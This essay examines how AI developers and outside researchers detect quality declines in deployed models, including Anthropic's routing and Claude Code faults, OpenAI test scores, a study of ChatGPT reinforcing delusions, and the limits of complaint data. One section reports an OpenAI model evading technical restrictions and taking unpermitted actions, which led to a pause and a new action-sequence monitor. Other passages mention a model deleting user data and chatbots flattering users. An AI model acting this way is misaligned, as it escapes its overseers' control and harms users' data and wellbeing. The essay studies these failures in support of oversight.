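The routing fault grew worse on 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers sent more of them to the wrong ones. The share of requests misrouted is a poor measure of how many people this affected. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during the period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages also tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a run of bad replies while others noticed nothing. For the same model, the misrouted share peaked at 0.18% of requests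 through Amazon's service and was below 0.0004% through Google's.

Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final result can miss the mistake. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. If a misrouted reply were 20 percentage points more likely to be wrong, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower average accuracy by only 0.16 points, which an ordinary benchmark would almost certainly miss. Misrouting 16% of requests would lower it by 3.2 points. A larger sample helps only if the test requests pass through the same routing as customers' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on its live systems.

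Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first fault, because the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Even then, it didn't immediately connect a jump in complaints on 29 August with that day's load change. The three faults had different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read.

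User complaints also led Anthropic to correct its account of which models were affected. Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) quotes a notice from 9 September that listed the compiler bug as resolved and named only Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Users then reported similar problems with Opus 3, and on 12 September Anthropic added that model to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

Anthropic describes all this as a loss of quality, and its account contains no evidence that anyone was harmed. A user can easily spot a Thai word in an English reply and ask again. But the consequences depend on how the reply is used. If the same fault had changed a digit in a drug dose, the reply would have looked normal. Anthropic's figures count misrouted requests and don't cover what people did with the answers, so they can't rule out harm either.

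### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Complaints about Claude Code led Anthropic to publish another account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, in April 2026. It traces the decline in quality to three separate product changes, and monitoring failed differently in each case.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered its agent's default reasoning level from high to medium because the agent sometimes thought for so long that it seemed frozen. Internal tests had correctly shown that the change would make results slightly worse and waits much shorter. Anthropic misjudged how much worse users would accept, and it reversed the change on 7 April after they objected.

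**Lost reasoning.** An update on 26 March was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour away. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so the agent forgot why it was doing things. The bug passed human and automated reviews, automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. An unrelated display change hid it in most sessions. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April, after spending more than a week finding and confirming the cause.

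On 16 April, after several weeks of tests had found no decline, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the length of replies. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. It gives no sample size or confidence interval for the 3% drop. When many evaluations are run, one may show a drop by chance, although a drop in both models makes that less likely.

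None of the three changes affected the API. A customer comparing the API's March and April replies with a two-sample test would probably have found no difference, even though Claude Code users were getting worse results.

Outside evidence came from the agent's session records. InfoQ (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, the steps in which an agent uses another program. She found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first to editing code first, and that it reasoned less deeply. This is stronger evidence than a general impression because other people can check the counts. But Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, and a change in the work people gave the agent could also alter the counts. Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples made it possible to find and fix the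 problems.

### A decline that OpenAI measured before release

Monitors sometimes detect the change. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, to make its replies shorter and less flattering, and kept the model's name the same. Infobae reports that in OpenAI's own tests, published the same day, the updated model made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six measures.

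| OpenAI's test | Version of 7 October | Version of 29 October |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of health replies, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |
| Health questions, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| Harder health questions | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| Mental health situations | 51.73 | 48.68 |

Publishing these figures fits OpenAI's 2025 promise to describe the limitations of small updates. The mental health score fell by 3.05 points, with a standard error of about 0.97 for the new version. If the old version's score was equally uncertain and the two errors were independent, the 90% interval for the fall runs from 0.8 to 5.3 points. The fall is statistically significant, but whether it was acceptable depends on how large a fall OpenAI would tolerate, and Infobae mentions no such limit.

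Whether the new version looks better or worse also depends on which earlier model it is compared with. It still made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Luna, the model from August, so OpenAI could describe it as an improvement over nearly three months or a decline over three weeks. All these scores come from test questions, so they don't show whether users received worse care. A model that flatters users less might even be safer for some people despite making more mistakes.

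### Did ChatGPT-5 reverse its behaviour in two months?

Outsiders have to work out whether a model has changed under the same name. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to people drifting into delusions or conspiracy theories. They used 14 opening messages, such as one from a person who thinks everyday noises are answering their thoughts. Another language model, Kimi K2, then played the user for 20 turns. They ran each opening message on ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, through both the chat window and the API, for a total of 56 conversations.

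Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every reply for four harmful behaviours (flattery, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four helpful ones (disagreeing, calming the user, changing the subject to something safer and suggesting outside help). They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

The comparison over time uses only part of this material. It sets the team's API tests from early October 2025 against an August run by SpiralBench, an existing benchmark whose design the team had borrowed. Both runs used the same 14 openings, and GPT-5 graded the conversations. In August, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October, helpful behaviour exceeded harmful behaviour by a factor of the same order of magnitude. The research assistants, who graded only the October conversations, found a smaller ratio of about 2.6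 to 1 in favour of helpful behaviour.

ChatGPT-4o's results stayed roughly the same between August and October. This is a partial control, because a difference in how the two teams ran or graded the conversations would probably have affected both models. It is good evidence that ChatGPT-5 behaved differently in October than in August on these 14 openings, but nobody repeated the ChatGPT-5 test within either month, so the comparison lacks a null test.

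The study can't establish what caused the difference. Kirgis and colleagues quote OpenAI's documentation, which says that the API name they used points to whichever version of GPT-5 is currently in ChatGPT, so a change under that name is normal. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) records a 3 October update meant to help the default model recognise distress, which OpenAI says reduced undesirable responses by 65–80%. That update fits the timing and direction of the difference, but the tests took place in "early October" and may have begun before it reached the API. A new system prompt or filter could also have contributed.

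The results for ChatGPT-4o held up over the same two months, so Kirgis and colleagues go too far in concluding that rapid changes of this kind make safety benchmarking "practically for naught". A benchmark result applies to one version at one time, so it needs to include the version and date. A name may not identify the version, even on a single day. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) explains that ChatGPT received a new GPT-5.6 Sol while OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, kept the July one, and distinguishes the two by month.

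The same study found that testing through the API can misrepresent what people experience, so a monitor that used only the API would have measured noticeably different behaviour from what users saw. ChatGPT-4o had a harmful behaviour score of 12.70 through the API and 7.40 in the chat window, where it also suggested outside help about 40 times as often.

The grades have weaknesses as a measure of harm. Harmful advice, the most directly dangerous of the eight behaviours, was also the hardest to measure, since the two research assistants' ratings of it had a correlation of only 0.09, the lowest of the eight. The user was simulated and couldn't be harmed, and the conversations were shorter than many real ones.

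### Stopping a system after a few incidents

Developers sometimes have good reason to act without estimating a rate. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Only OpenAI's staff could use it, under monitoring. In several incidents, the model got round technical restrictions and took actions its users had not permitted. OpenAI's usual pre-deployment tests had not revealed this behaviour, partly because each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence was not.

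OpenAI paused access because of these incidents. It published no rate of such incidents for the new model or earlier ones, but it didn't need one, because a reader of the logs could see what the model had done and that it was unacceptable. Earlier models usually stopped when they met such a restriction, so there was little doubt that the behavior was new.

A single incident can be enough to justify a pause. Suppose a company sees one serious incident in 200 sessions. The 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.01% to 2.8%, which is much too wide to show that the rate has risen. But if staff plan another 1,000 sessions next week, even the lowest rate in that range gives a 12% chance of at least one more incident. If an incident could cost $100 million and a week's pause costs $1 million, pausing makes sense whenever the chance of an incident is above 1%, so the company can decide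 without a more precise estimate of the rate.

This argument depends on how severe the failure is and whether there is something safer to return to. If the older version fails in the same way, going back to it doesn't help. Pausing an internal tool is also much less disruptive than switching off a service that patients rely on. Stopping everything after each minor error would soon make a service unusable, so a company should decide in advance which incidents are serious enough to justify it.

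Resuming access requires better evidence than pausing it. OpenAI trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, built new tests from the incidents, and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can interrupt it. OpenAI checked the monitor by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access, and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

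This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. OpenAI gives no counts, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier actions in the replays. The cases were failures OpenAI already knew about, so they can't show how well the monitor catches new kinds of failure. OpenAI also doesn't say how many sessions took place during the several weeks without a serious problem, which makes that result harder to interpret.

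### What are complaints worth as evidence?

Users' complaints meet the basic condition for an independent outcome, because people write them without knowing a monitor's score. (Thumbs-down ratings lose some of this independence once a company trains and tests its model on them.) But the number of complaints depends on more than the number of failures:

complaints = conversations × failure rate × share of failures that users report + complaints about things that are not failures

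Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a week, 1,000 of them go badly, and users report 1% of those. The company receives 10 valid complaints a week. If a news story makes users three times as likely to report a problem, the company receives 30, even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

OpenAI faced this uncertainty in autumn 2025, when public complaints about Codex increased around the launch of a new model. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the investigation. Neither the staff's own experience nor the main product statistics had shown a decline. A dedicated team spent a week testing possible causes and found several small faults but no single large one. The small faults included slightly worse performance on some older hardware and a bug that could make the model switch languages mid-answer. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

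More people were using Codex, more often and with more complicated setups, which could have caused some of the increase in complaints. OpenAI also improved its feedback command and encouraged people to use it. Afterward, the team was sorting through more than 100 reports a day, but that figure can't be compared with the number of reports before these changes.

Complaints can also be accurate without revealing a danger. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was strangely overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal habits. It found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175%, according to the copy of its post on traeai. This change was easy to measure but harmed almost nobody.

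The more serious problem is that some harms are unlikely to produce complaints. A programmer who finds Korean text in an English answer will probably report it, but a person whose delusions the chatbot has confirmed may be delighted with the reply. In the A/B test of April 2025, users liked a version that OpenAI withdrew within days.

Users may complain most about a change that makes them safer. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many people complained that it was colder, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. Yet in the chat-window tests by Kirgis and colleagues that October, ChatGPT-5 showed less than a third as much harmful behaviour as ChatGPT-4o. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study in which some users of AI companions grieved when an update changed the companion's personality. That distress is a real harm, but it differs from a reinforced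 delusion, and a count of complaints would not separate the two.

Reports of individual incidents are better evidence that a failure can happen than of how often it does. In July 2026, two users said that GPT-5.6 Sol had irreversibly deleted their data. An OpenAI employee replied that he had never seen anything like it, but The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch* points out that OpenAI's system card for the model described a comparable case. Together, the reports and the system card make the failure credible, but they don't show how often it happens or whether it was less common with the previous model.

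A company can learn more from complaints by recording the version, server and product behind each one, along with the number of conversations. OpenAI's improved feedback command could trace a report to the exact hardware that had produced the answer. Publicity should affect reporting about equally across servers, so if one server produces twice as many complaints per conversation as the rest, it probably has a fault. This comparison fails when an update reaches everyone at once, so there is good reason to release updates gradually.

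The company still has to review a random sample of conversations or contact a random sample of users to find harms that nobody reports. The health company could ask 1,000 users a week later whether they had needed urgent care. Some wouldn't answer, and those who became most ill might be the least likely to. But the survey would reach people who had been satisfied with bad advice.
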